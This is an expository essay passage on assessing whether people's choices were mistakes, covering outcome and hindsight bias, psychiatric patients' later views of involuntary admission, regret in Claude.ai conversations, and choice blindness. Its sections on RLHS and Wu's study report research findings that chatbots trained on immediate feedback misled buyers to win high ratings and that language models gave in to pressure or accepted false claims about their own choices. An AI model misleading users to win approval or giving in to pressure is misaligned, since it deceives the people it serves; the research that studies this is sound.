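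Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite decision inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a 55-year-old man has a heart condition that causes him pain and has forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients die from it. If we count only years of life and assume that survivors live to 70 on average, the operation gives him an expected 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 more years, compared with 10 without it. The students gave his physician's decision to operate an average rating of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across seven such pairs of cases, decisions with good outcomes scored 0.70 higher.

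The students had all the relevant information the physician had, so the outcome gave them no further evidence of how well he had decided. Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes can be fair evidence in other cases. If we don't know what a physician knew, a death is some reason to suspect that he overlooked something. Someone judging her own past choice has less reason to rely on the outcome, since she was there, although she may have forgotten what she knew.

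Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people online. Each person saw only one version, and so could not copy an earlier rating, as many of the original students had done. The gap was larger:

| Who decided | Average rating if the operation succeeded | Average rating if it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 |
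| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 |

Only 44 participants said that the outcome should not affect the rating, and even they gave ratings of 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a failure. Most of the others said it should count. So when people call a decision a mistake, some may partly mean that it went badly, and they might stand by that on reflection. A tester who wants to know what people endorse can't simply overrule them, even though Baron and Hershey would call this a bias. The tester can instead ask whether the worker is sorry about how things turned out and, separately, whether she would choose differently knowing only what she knew then.

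### Remembering what one knew

The second question depends on the worker's memory of what she expected. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, first published in 1975, Fischhoff (2003) describes how knowing an outcome changes people's sense of how likely it had been. Students in Israel read about a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. Those who didn't know the result gave a British victory a 33.8 percent chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2 percent. Fischhoff told other groups that the Gurkhas had won or that the war had ended in stalemate, and each group found the outcome it had been told more likely. Across all his stories, reporting an outcome raised its estimated chance by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

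Fischhoff then asked other students to answer as if they did not know what had happened. Knowing the outcome still raised their estimates by 9.2 points. In a separate study, people estimated how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Mao, before President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. When they later tried to recall their estimates, they overstated the chances they had given to events they believed had happened. He points out that someone caught by surprise may then blame himself for ignoring a danger he never saw.

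Attempts to repeat the 1975 work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists three. Chen and colleagues (2021) found a clear effect when they repeated, with 890 participants, the experiment in which people try to ignore the outcome. The database records the other two, from 2024 and 2025, as failures. A tester can avoid relying on either result by writing down people's forecasts at the time they make their choices. If the worker says at thirty-five that she has a 30 percent chance of reaching seventy, the tester can read this back to her at seventy-one, when she may be sure she always expected a long life.

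### Coming to like what one chose

Bad outcomes and faulty memory can make people regret reasonable choices, but people can also talk themselves out of regretting bad ones. In 1956, the psychologist Jack Brehm asked women to rate household products such as a toaster and a desk lamp, choose one of two products to keep, and then rate everything again. They tended to rate the product they had chosen higher than before and the one they had turned down lower, most clearly when they had found the two about equally attractive. The usual explanation is that people are uncomfortable about giving up something good, so they play down its merits. A worker who cancels her pension and then decides that pensions are a swindle may be doing the same, and she would tell a tester that she has no regrets.

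Chen and Risen argued in 2010 that the experiment can't show this. Suppose a woman likes the toaster slightly more than the lamp, but her first ratings are rough and she gives each 5 points. She chooses the toaster. When she rates them again, more carefully, she gives the toaster 6 and the lamp 4. Brehm would have recorded a two-point shift toward her choice, but her liking never changed, and the choice only reflected a preference that her first ratings had missed.

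To demonstrate the problem, Chen and Risen had people rate things twice and choose only afterward. The ratings still moved toward whatever people later chose, even though the choice came too late to cause the shift. Later experiments designed to avoid the flaw have tended to find that choosing does change liking, but by less than earlier studies suggested. The tester faces the same problem with the worker. If the worker speaks more warmly of her decision five years later, she may be justifying it, or she may always have cared less about retirement than her first answers suggested.

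### Regrets that change with age

Regret also depends on whether a person acted or failed to act. In 1982, Kahneman and Tversky described two investors, one who switched his shares from one company to another and one who considered switching but didn't. Each would have been $1,200 better off if he had done the opposite. Nearly everyone they asked expected the one who switched to feel worse.

In 1994, Gilovich and Medvec asked people about their greatest regrets from the past week and from their whole lives. Regrets from the past week were split about evenly between things people had done and things they had not done, but over their whole lives, more than four in five most regretted something they had failed to do. Gilovich and Medvec suggested that people often repair the damage from a bad action or find some good in it, whereas nobody can say how well a missed opportunity might have turned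 out.

A tester who collected regrets only a week after people's choices would be more likely to reward a model for calling bold changes mistakes, while one who interviewed pensioners would be more likely to reward it for calling missed chances mistakes. The worker may regret the cancellation next month as a rash act, and at sixty-seven as thirty years of failing to save.

### Patients treated against their will

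Psychiatric patients are among the few people who have had a stranger judge one of their choices an error, act on that judgment and later ask whether they agree. Doctors who admit someone to hospital against his will often judge that illness has impaired his decision to refuse treatment. Psychiatrists sometimes expect the patient to be grateful afterward, an idea that *Coercion in psychiatric care* calls the "Thank you" test. Detention doesn't always rest on a judgment of error, though. In England, for example, doctors can also detain a patient to protect other people, which doesn't imply that he is making a mistake by his own standards.

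Katsakou and Priebe (2006), in *Outcomes of involuntary hospital admission*, reviewed 18 studies and found that between 33 and 81 percent of patients later thought their admission justified or their treatment beneficial. Almost any view of the practice could find support somewhere in that range. Later studies differ just as much:

| Where | When researchers asked | Patients who answered | Share who approved |
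|---|---|---|---|
| One London hospital, patients who had regained the capacity to decide | After about a month | 35 | 83% |
| Ten European countries | After three months | 1,353 | 62.6% |
| 22 hospitals in England | After a year | 396 | 40% |

Approval appears to fade with time, but the figures can't establish this because the patients and the questions also differed. Only the London group consisted entirely of people who could make their own decisions again, and 14 of its 35 members had entered hospital without being formally detained.

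*Retrospective views of psychiatric inpatients regaining mental capacity* (2009) reports on interviews with 200 new patients at the Maudsley Hospital in London. The researchers tested whether patients could understand the relevant information, appreciate how it applied to them, reason about it and express a choice. They judged that 115 lacked the capacity to decide about their main treatment. About a month later, they repeated the test and asked patients whether doctors had made the right decisions on their behalf. Of the 35 who had regained capacity, 29 said yes. Of the 49 who had not regained it but could answer the question, 20 said yes.

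The 83 percent figure is closer to reflective endorsement than the others because it comes from people who were able to think the decision through, but it may be partly circular. A patient who insists he was never ill may fail the part of the test about appreciating his situation, and he is also likely to disapprove of his treatment. If assessors count his disagreement as a sign of illness, they exclude a critic of the doctors from the group whose opinion matters most. The researchers stress that the test concerns how a patient decides, not what he decides. They assessed capacity before asking patients what they thought of their treatment, which reduces the problem but can't eliminate it.

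### Who the researchers could not ask

At the Maudsley, the researchers lost touch with 21 of the 115 patients, and another 10 could not answer the question. Of the rest, 49 said yes and 35 did not. If all 31 missing patients had disapproved, 49 of the 115, or 43 percent, would have approved. If all 31 had approved, the total would have been 80, or 70 percent. This range leaves out the 150 people whom the researchers never interviewed on admission.

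The study of 22 English hospitals, run from Queen Mary University of London, lost many more patients before the one-year interview. The researchers identified 1,570 patients whom doctors had admitted or detained against their will, interviewed 778 within a week of admission and reached 396 a year later. Patients rated their admission from 0 (entirely wrong) to 10 (entirely right), and the researchers counted only scores above 5 as approval. About 158 patients approved, which is 40 percent of those who answered but only 10 percent of the 1,570. If everyone who didn't answer had approved, the share of the 1,570 would have been 85 percent.

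Neither extreme is likely, but the missing patients probably differed from the rest. The patients whom the researchers reached after a year were older than those they lost, and more likely to be white and to be women. The researchers thought approval might have been even lower if they had reached everyone. Someone who is still angry with the hospital has little reason to discuss it with a researcher. Others may have refused because they had recovered and wanted to forget the experience. *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes*, which covers the ten European countries, reached 66.7 percent of its patients at three months, so its figure of 62.6 percent has a narrower range of error.

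People who later approved may have agreed with the doctors from the beginning, so researchers need each patient's opinion at admission to find out how many changed their minds. The MacArthur Coercion Study in the United States collected these opinions, and according to *Coercion in psychiatric care*, about half of the patients who at first denied needing hospital later changed their view. That is better evidence than a final approval rate because it covers only people who had disagreed.

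### Whether treatment produced the approval

A patient may approve of his admission because treatment restored his judgment and he can now see that he was ill. He may also approve because he absorbed the staff's account of his illness, or simply because he is pleased to feel better. Katsakou and Priebe found that patients who improved more tended to judge their admission more favorably. Restored judgment would produce this pattern, but so would rating the decision by its outcome, as the students did with the bypass operation.

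In hospital, some patients may also say what they think will get them home sooner. At the Maudsley, the interviewers stressed that they were independent of the medical team and that patients' answers would not affect their treatment, but a patient on a locked ward has good reason to be careful. The researchers also recognized that people who had loudly refused treatment might find it hard to back down.

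How doctors treated patients also affected whether they later approved of their admission. In the ten-country study, 57.7 percent of patients who had been medicated by force later approved, compared with 64.6 percent of those who had not. In England, patients who were more satisfied with their care in the first week were more likely to approve a year later, while diagnosis and symptom severity did not predict approval. Patients who were coping better with daily life when they arrived were less likely to approve. Perhaps they didn't remember being very ill, or were right that they hadn't needed to be admitted.

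Illness can also change what a person cares about, as the vampire bite does in L. A. Paul's example. *Severe and Enduring Eating Disorders* reports interviews with patients, over half of whom had been through formal compulsory treatment. Many later accepted that hospital or forced care had been necessary, especially to restore their weight, though often with mixed feelings. If a woman's illness makes her value thinness above her health and treatment weakens that desire, she will judge her earlier refusal by new values. Most people would reasonably trust the recovered patient over the starving one, but they are then choosing her later values over her earlier ones. Her approval can't justify that choice, because a treatment that made people value obedience would win their approval too.

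No study of this kind can show how the same patients would have felt if doctors had respected their refusal. A tester could compare them with similar patients whom doctors left untreated, since some doctors and shifts detain people more readily than others. Another option is to ask patients who have had one episode, once they are well and some time has passed since treatment, whether doctors should override them in the next. The first treatment may still have shaped their answer, but the outcome of the next treatment can't, because they answer beforehand.

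The tester would also have to ask separately about the refusal and about what doctors did in response. In later interviews by Katsakou and others, some patients with mixed feelings believed that they had needed treatment and that hospital had prevented further harm, but thought that care at home or a shorter, voluntary stay might have been enough. Such a patient might agree that refusing all help was a mistake and still say that his admission was wrong. If the tester recorded only the patient's opinion of the admission, the machine's correct judgment that the refusal was a mistake would be marked as an error.

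## Signs of regret in records of AI use

The psychiatric researchers had to find their patients again to ask about regret, and they lost many to follow-up. People who act on a chatbot's advice sometimes return to the same conversation to complain about the result, so the company that runs the chatbot may already have a record of their regret. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for such records in a random sample of 1,499,397 conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, the public website for Anthropic's chatbot Claude.

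### A search in three steps

The researchers wanted to find conversations that led people to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that weren't really their own, or act against their values. They give the example of someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might wrongly tell her that the land is only scrub. It might pressure her into putting jobs above wildlife when she otherwise wouldn't. Or it might draft a public comment that misstates her view, which she sends because she is short of time.

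The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what a person values, so they mainly measured risk. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, discarded conversations with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, and kept 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated each of the three kinds of risk in every remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. For actions, asking whether to send a message now counts as mild risk, and handing over decisions in many parts of life counts as severe. Where the risk was moderate or severe, Opus also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as stated regret. No one read the December conversations or contacted the users.

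### When a complaint counts

In the search for false beliefs, Opus could count regret or resentment only if the user directed it at the AI for creating or reinforcing the belief. "I feel foolish for believing what you told me" would count, but annoyance at a technical fault would not. If it was unclear what the regret was about, Opus had to answer "unknown." The belief also had to be false, so an AI confirming a user's correct suspicion did not count as harm.

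This rule fits a study of AI influence, but it excludes much of the evidence that a tester of verdicts would want. Suppose the worker who canceled her pension contribution asks a chatbot about rental agreements and mentions that she wishes she had kept paying in. Her remark is evidence that canceling was a mistake by her own standards, but the search would exclude it because the chatbot had nothing to do with the choice. Her regret would count if the chatbot had told her that employers never really pay their share.

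Opus could record a harmful false belief if the user expressed regret, described acting on the belief, or said that the conversation had made her more certain of it. The resulting rates therefore measure more than regret.

### What the search found

Opus found signs of harm from false beliefs in 0.048 percent of all conversations (roughly 720) and from actions in 0.018 percent (roughly 270). It found no signs of harm from value judgments.

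The clearest regret came from people who had sent messages drafted by the AI to partners, relatives or people they were dating. Some wrote "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition." Many of these messages had led to rejection or a worse quarrel, so some of the regret may have been about the reply, as with the man who regretted lending money to Jim until Jim repaid him. But someone who complains that a message didn't sound like her might have regretted sending it even if the reply had been friendly.

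Most users with false beliefs kept believing them and expressed no regret. Some thanked the AI for opening their eyes to a conspiracy. Opus may well have been right that the conspiracy didn't exist, but it was judging these users by the facts, as if checking their beliefs against a textbook. The transcripts don't show whether the users would agree with Opus after seeing better information.

Sharma and colleagues treat both rates as lower bounds. A user may regret following the advice but never tell the AI. She may also not notice for years, if ever, that she acted against her values. The researchers analyzed each conversation separately, so they would miss regret that a user expressed in a new one. For the same reasons, they don't take the absence of cases about value judgments as evidence that none occurred.

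The method also misses other cases. When the researchers tested the screening step on 5,000 conversations, Haiku discarded 11.7 percent of those that Opus rated as moderate or severe for at least one kind of risk. Opus also did not check for regret in conversations it had rated as mild.

False alarms would push the rates in the other direction. The researchers adjusted Opus's instructions until its answers matched their own judgments on a handful of real cases. They argue that a model prone to false alarms would have produced many obvious ones when they scanned the larger dataset. That is reasonable, but even a low rate of false alarms matters when real cases are rare. The researchers analyzed 13,172 conversations with a moderate or severe risk for actions. If Opus searched about that many for signs of harm, a false alarm in one of every hundred would account for about half of the 270 cases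 it found.

### Agreement with a rater and agreement with the user

To check Opus's risk ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on seven scales. Three scales covered the kinds of risk, and four covered conditions that might make harm more likely, such as emotional attachment to the AI. Opus matched this person's rating in 74 percent of the 350 ratings and came within one level in 96 percent. The 96 percent figure is weaker evidence of agreement than it may seem, because the scales have only four levels, and a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe."

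This check shows that Opus reads a transcript much as another reader would. The human rater had no more information about the users than Opus did. Both might conclude that a woman who asks the AI to write every message to her former husband has stopped thinking for herself, when she may just hate writing and have told the AI exactly what she wanted to say. The rater's agreement is therefore third-party consensus, and it comes from only one person.

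Only the woman could confirm or reject the judgment, and these records include her view only if she happened to comment. Her silence could mean that she was satisfied, that she was unhappy but never came back, or that she hasn't yet noticed anything wrong. Such comments can therefore support some ratings but rarely contradict them. The researchers recommend interviewing users in future work.

The records could still be used for a better test than the one the researchers ran. Opus read whole conversations, so a bitter remark at the end could have raised its rating of the risk. For instance, the researchers found that signs of harm were more common when users treated the AI as an authority, but Opus had judged both from the same transcript. A tester could cut each conversation off before any regret appears, have the model rate what remains, and check whether regret follows more often after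 high ratings than after low ones.

### More thumbs-up for riskier conversations

Claude users can also mark an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Sharma and colleagues applied the same ratings to more than 500,000 conversations with this feedback from late 2024 to late 2025. For each of the three kinds of risk, conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up than the average for all conversations with feedback.

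Among conversations where Opus found signs of harm, those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs still received more thumbs-up than average, but those with harmful actions or value judgments received far fewer. The low approval for actions is partly a result of the method, because Opus looked for people who expressed regret. The high approval for false beliefs is more informative, since it suggests that people can like a conversation that misled them as long as they don't know it.

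People who rate conversations may not be typical users, each rating applied to the whole conversation, and no one can know how the same people would have rated a more cautious answer. Even so, the result is a serious problem for using immediate approval as a reference measure. Suppose a man asks the AI for a breakup message, gives the draft a thumbs-up, sends it and regrets it the next morning. A model that called sending it a mistake would be marked wrong if tested against his rating, even though he later came to agree. If approval is high in the riskiest conversations, a tester who relied on it would mark down correct verdicts most often there. The rating also reflects the AI's help, so a person can give a thumbs-up because they liked the help and still doubt the decision.

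Developers rarely train on raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone, so the researchers also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. They generated 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to invite the risky behavior, and used the reward model to pick the best ones. This did not change the share of risky answers much. The reward model did not favor such answers, as users seemed to, but it did little to discourage them.

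### Rating the advice after seeing the outcome

One remedy is to wait until people know what happened before asking for their rating. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, proposes a version without the wait, in which a model simulates what would happen next and an evaluator gives a rating after seeing the result.

Liang and colleagues argue that a person who rates advice immediately has to predict how it will turn out, and that the advice itself shapes the prediction. If a shop's chatbot falsely tells a customer that the cheapest television has the resolution he needs, he expects to be happy with it and gives a high rating. They call the benefit he expects, given his beliefs after the conversation, the *foresight value*. Training a chatbot to raise it rewards the chatbot for making customers too optimistic. The *hindsight value*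 is the expected benefit according to a *world model*, a system that predicts outcomes. The developer can keep the conversation out of the world model's input, so that flattering words about the television cannot change the predicted outcome.

They also calculate how far into the future an evaluator has to see. Suppose that each period brings a benefit between r_min and r_max, and that each period counts for γ times as much as the one before, where γ is between 0 and 1. If the evaluator sees N periods, the part she doesn't see can change the difference in value between two pieces of advice by at most

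γᴺ⁺¹(r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ).

With benefits between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the error from stopping too early is at most 9 if she sees no later periods, about 3.1 if she sees ten, and about 0.05 if she sees fifty. As she sees more periods, her ratings therefore approach those of someone who could see the whole future. The calculation assumes that what she wants stays the same throughout, and it doesn't cover the error from showing her a future that wouldn't have happened.

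Liang and colleagues trained small chatbots to advise on shopping, restaurants and online courses. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, served as both the customer who gave feedback and the world model that simulated outcomes. A purchase scored −1 if the product lacked a required feature. Otherwise, its score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. Buying nothing scored 0. In one shopping test, a chatbot trained on immediate feedback earned an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' purchases scored −0.71. A chatbot trained with simulated outcomes had a lower rating, 0.41, but a higher purchase score, 0.18.

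Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online and gave each a shopping task with a required feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback, and half used one trained with simulated outcomes. After rating the service, buyers learned whether the product had the feature, rated the service again, and chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers counted a return as regret.

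| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained with simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterward (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Purchase score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row would give a tester no reason to prefer either chatbot. A large gap appeared once buyers knew what they had bought.

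However, the task was much simpler than most real choices. The experimenters told people what to want, and nobody received a television. Buyers who learned that a product lacked the feature had an obvious reason to return it, so the study measured informed second choices based on assigned preferences. The information was also accurate because it came from the list of product features. The study supports training chatbots with simulated outcomes, but it did not test whether a simulated outcome can predict what a person will really regret.

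People may not regret a bad purchase if they learn only about the product they bought, even when that information is true. Liang and colleagues report a failure in which a simulated customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot, which had been trained with simulated outcomes, recommended a $950 model as the only suitable option, although another suitable one cost $770. The customer bought the $950 model. If he then learned that its racks did adjust, he would have no reason to complain. He would regret the purchase only if he also learned about the cheaper dishwasher.

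### Why a simulated future cannot confirm the verdict

Suppose a model classifies the worker's cancellation as a mistake. To check, the tester has the same model simulate her life to age sixty-seven, and the simulated woman says she wishes she had kept paying into her pension. The tester has learned nothing new about the worker, because the model's assumptions about pensions and people like her produced both the verdict and the regret.

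Running the simulation many times doesn't correct the model's errors. If, to use invented numbers, the model predicts that 80 percent of people who cancel will regret it when only 40 percent do, about 8,000 of 10,000 simulated cancellations would lead to regret. The tester's estimate would be very precise but twice the true rate.

This is compatible with the theory behind RLHS, which requires only that the conversation not influence the simulated outcome. A world model can meet that condition and still be wrong. The theory is about incentives, and a chatbot has no incentive to exaggerate if exaggeration can't improve its rating. Liang and colleagues even used the small chatbot's own model to simulate the outcomes, and its purchase score fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. But a simulator can get a television's resolution from a product list, and it has no similar source for what the worker's life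 will be like at sixty-seven.

The test improves if the real worker reacts to the simulated future, because she can give the tester facts the model lacked. If she looks at a meager retirement and says she would still rather have paid for her parent's care, she has rejected the verdict that she made a mistake. Her agreement would be harder to interpret, because the simulation may have shown her a poor old age but left out a house she will inherit. In that case, she would be agreeing only that her choice would have been a mistake without the inheritance.

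Liang and colleagues did compare their simulated customer with real people, and in all ten shopping scenarios it preferred the same store as the majority of 30 participants. A simulator that agreed with the majority 80 percent of the time would still match it in all ten about one time in nine. Each scenario also set a fixed requirement, which left little room for participants to want different things.

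### Predicting regret over a phone

Predictions of regret can be tested only by comparing them with what people report. Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026) did this for social media in *Before You Scroll Again*. For a week, 21 Android users, mostly undergraduates, wore a cheap smartwatch while an app recorded which other apps they opened. After a social media session, the app prompted them to rate their regret from 1 to 7. The study collected 1,445 rated sessions, far fewer than the Claude records, but each one includes the user's own report of regret.

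How long someone spent on an app was a weak guide to regret. Whether participants said they had spent more or less time than they intended was about twice as strongly associated with regret. When both were included in one analysis, the estimate for session length fell from 0.36 to 0.18, while the estimate for the gap between intention and use barely changed, from 0.76 to 0.72. According to Ahmed and colleagues, Guo and others had found a similar pattern in more than 34,000 phone screenshots, with regret highest when people strayed from what they had opened the phone to do. A model given only a record that someone watched videos for an hour would therefore need to know her plan before calling the hour a mistake. But participants reported the gap and the regret in the same short survey, so a self-critical mood could have raised both.

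The researchers then tried to predict regret from information available before each session began. They measured success by the chance that the model ranked a randomly chosen regretted session above one the person didn't regret, where guessing gives 0.5. The average was 0.732 using phone records alone and 0.740 with watch data added. The score reached 0.70, the researchers' threshold for a useful prediction, for only five of 19 participants individually.

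These numbers depend on what counts as a regretted session. Ahmed and colleagues counted any session that a person rated above her own median. A rating of 2 therefore counts as regret for someone who usually answers 1, but a rating of 6 does not for someone who usually answers 6. This suits an app that warns people before their worse sessions. Testing verdicts would require a fixed standard, because a person could regret nearly every session and this measure would treat most of them as fine.

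The test may also have been easier than predicting the future. The model that used both phone and watch data relied on four inputs, and three of them (the day of the week, and the previous day's screen time and step count) stay the same all day. Because the researchers split each person's sessions at random, the model could train on some of a participant's Tuesday sessions and predict others from the same day. It may have partly learned which days were bad for that participant. Training on the first days of the week and predicting the last ones would avoid this.

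The ratings also came within an hour of the sessions, because the researchers discarded later ones. They found almost no relationship between regret and delay within that hour. An hour is long enough for someone to notice she has stayed up too late, but a student who regrets an evening of videos on Tuesday may feel differently after she passes Wednesday's exam.

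## Asking people whether their choice was a mistake

The phone users rated their own regret, and no model told them beforehand what to think. A tester who already has a verdict on the worker's pension can ask her about it in several ways, and the wording can change the answer:

- "Was canceling a mistake?"
- "How sure are you that you chose best?"
- "Do you agree with this account of your mistake?"

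She might say that canceling wasn't a mistake, admit that she is very unsure, and still agree with a well-written account of how she neglected her old age. All three answers can be sincere. The first is her opinion of the choice, the second is doubt about her ability to work out which option was best, and the third is partly a response to the account's writer.

### Drinking more than one should

A direct question works best for mistakes that people notice themselves making, such as lapses of self-control. Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky (2019), in *Regressive Sin Taxes, With an Application to the Optimal Soda Tax*, used answers to such questions in a survey to calculate how high a tax on sugary drinks should be. One reason for such a tax is that drinkers impose costs on others, such as health care costs. Another is that people may drink more than is good for them because they know little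 about nutrition or lack self-control. Purchase records alone can't distinguish these people from those who simply love soda.

The researchers therefore combined the market research firm Nielsen's records of household purchases with their own survey of nutrition knowledge and self-control. One question asked whether people had sugary drinks more often than they should. The researchers compared households with similar tastes and circumstances but different answers, and attributed the remaining difference in purchases to poor knowledge or self-control. As a made-up example, if well-informed households with good self-control bought 60 ounces a week and otherwise similar households bought 90, the second group's overconsumption would be 30 ounces, or a third of what it bought. In the researchers' model, the best federal tax was between 1 and 2.1 cents per ounce. The best tax for a single city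 could be up to 60 percent lower, because people can shop outside the city.

The survey answers only had to sort people into groups, since the purchase records supplied the amounts. But "more than I should" is ambiguous. A man who loves soda and doesn't want to cut down may say it because his doctor disapproves, and he will also buy a lot of soda. If many people answer like him, the comparison will count some of their enjoyment as error. Similarly, the worker may agree that she saves less than she should but not think that canceling was a mistake. A tester could then ask whose standard she has in mind.

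*Sin Taxes* (Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky, 2023) also lists limited attention, misunderstanding of financial products and overconfidence among the ways people harm themselves. Direct questions are much less useful for these, because people who hold a false belief don't know it is false. If the worker never understood that her employer was adding money, she will sincerely say that canceling was not a mistake.

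### How sure people are that they chose best

People can sometimes tell that they may have made a mistake without knowing what it was. In *Cognitive Uncertainty* (2023), Enke and Graeber study people's uncertainty about which decision is best for them given what they can know in advance. This differs from uncertainty about how things will turn out, which lowered people's confidence in the gambles that Bernheim and colleagues studied. For example, someone can be certain that she would pay exactly $5 for a lottery ticket without knowing whether it will win.

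The researchers measure cognitive uncertainty by asking people for a range that they are certain contains their best answer, as VoxEU's *cognitive uncertainty* explains. For example, a woman might offer $20 for a 10 percent chance of $100 and say the right price for her is between $5 and $35. Her wide range shows that she doesn't trust her $20 offer.

Enke and Graeber found that people with more of this uncertainty responded too weakly to differences in probability when they chose between risky options, formed beliefs and forecast economic variables. On average, their decisions were closer to the middle. As a made-up example, someone who moves every probability 30 percent of the way toward 50 percent treats a 10 percent chance as 22 percent and a 90 percent chance as 78 percent, so she will pay too much for long shots and too little for near certainties. The pattern appeared both when people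 were unsure without any intervention and when the experimenters made the problem complicated.

Self-reported doubt therefore gives a tester some information about error, even though the person can't say what she got wrong. A lack of doubt is less informative, because people can be confident and mistaken. The worker who misunderstood her employer's contribution, for example, may be sure of her choice. If she instead says that the right contribution for her could be anything from nothing to 8 percent of her salary, she has neither confirmed nor rejected the verdict that canceling was a mistake, and the tester should record that she doesn't know.

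People are also more likely to take advice when they doubt their own judgment. In Enke and Graeber (2021), *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice*, people who were nervous about making mistakes were twice as likely to follow expert advice to be more patient. Like the people who changed their gambles to fit a rule, they may only have been deferring, so a tester needs to know how sure the worker was before she saw the verdict.

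### Defending a choice one never made

In an experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, people looked at pairs of female faces, picked the more attractive one, and explained their choice while holding the photograph. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes how, in three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the face they had rejected. Participants missed 87 percent of the swaps at the time, and 70 percent remained undetected after the experiment. Some justified their choice with features that only the wrong face had. The researchers called this *choice blindness*.

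In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) repeated the experiment with AI-written answers like those that annotators compare in RLHF. Fifty people each compared pairs of answers and then explained their choices. For four of each person's choices, the explanation page showed the rejected answer as the chosen one. Participants missed 91 percent of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One participant had preferred an answer that traced Lucifer's name "morning star" to the planet Venus. When the page showed the other answer, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

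The worker may accept a false account of her motives even more easily, because she has no photograph or saved text to compare it with. If a model told her that she canceled because retirement felt unreal, she could come up with a memory that fits.

Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, doubt that people are blind to the swaps. They had 41 people choose between photographs on a computer and swapped eight of each person's choices. Participants pointed out 56.4 percent of the swaps at once. Afterward, the researchers told them about the swaps and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet showing all the photographs. These answers brought the share of swaps identified to 92.1 percent. Participants' pupils also widened when the wrong picture appeared, even on swaps they didn't mention.

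Ten participants never mentioned a swap during the experiment, but they later identified an average of 6.7 of the eight swaps. Nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had made up reasons for choices they hadn't made. These participants had plenty of time and the experiment used no sleight of hand, so the result doesn't prove that participants in other studies noticed as much. In Wu's experiment, 40 percent showed some sign of awareness, but even those who later described the swaps had missed most of the swaps made on them.

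A tester records the same false "yes" whether people fail to notice or notice and keep quiet. The remedy depends on which happened, because someone who noticed but kept quiet might speak up if the tester made it easy to object.

People who accept an altered answer as their own often don't stick with it. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014) had 88 people rate faces on a 10-point scale and later explain their ratings. The researchers had moved three of the ratings by three points, and participants missed about 41 percent of these changes. When participants were then told that some ratings were false and asked for the originals, they gave the altered rating only 3 percent of the time. Sometimes the false choice does change what people like. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*,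 Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) report studies in which people liked a rejected option more within seconds of the experimenter presenting it as their choice. Wu also cites an experiment in which secretly reversing people's answers about politics changed how they intended to vote.

Having a language model play the worker doesn't avoid these problems. Wu falsely told 15 models, in a neutral tone, that they had chosen the answer they had rejected. Nine almost never accepted this, but some of them had apparently just checked the claim against the reasons they had written earlier. When DeepSeek-R1's earlier reply contained only its choice, it accepted 51.7 percent of the false claims, compared with 1.5 percent when the reply included reasons. When Wu instead pressed models to abandon a choice they had actually made, the typical model gave in about 91 percent of the time.

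### What people can say about their own errors

Some parts of a verdict are hard to confirm by introspection. Wu summarizes an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which shoppers judged four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and people pointed to differences in quality that didn't exist.

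So if a model's explanation is that the worker canceled because "cancel" was the first button on the form, her denial is weak evidence against it, and if the explanation is a quarrel with her boss, her agreement is weak evidence for it. Her answers are much more reliable about whether she wants more money at sixty-seven and what she would give up now to have it. A tester should ask separately about the cause and about what she wants, and give less weight to her answer about the cause.

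People also tend to think that they are less biased than others. Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross named this the *bias blind spot* in 2002, after participants who read descriptions of several common biases rated themselves as less susceptible than the average American. A worker with this tendency may agree that most people save too little but reject a correct judgment that she does too. This affects answers in the opposite direction from choice blindness, but the two effects may not cancel out.

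People agree with other verdicts because they would fit almost anyone. In the late 1940s, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave his students a personality test, then gave them all the same profile, presented as if it were individual and taken largely from an astrology book. On average, they rated its accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5. Psychologists call this the *Forer effect*. People who had canceled a pension would probably agree just as readily with "You sometimes put today's worries ahead of your future", and so would most people who hadn't.

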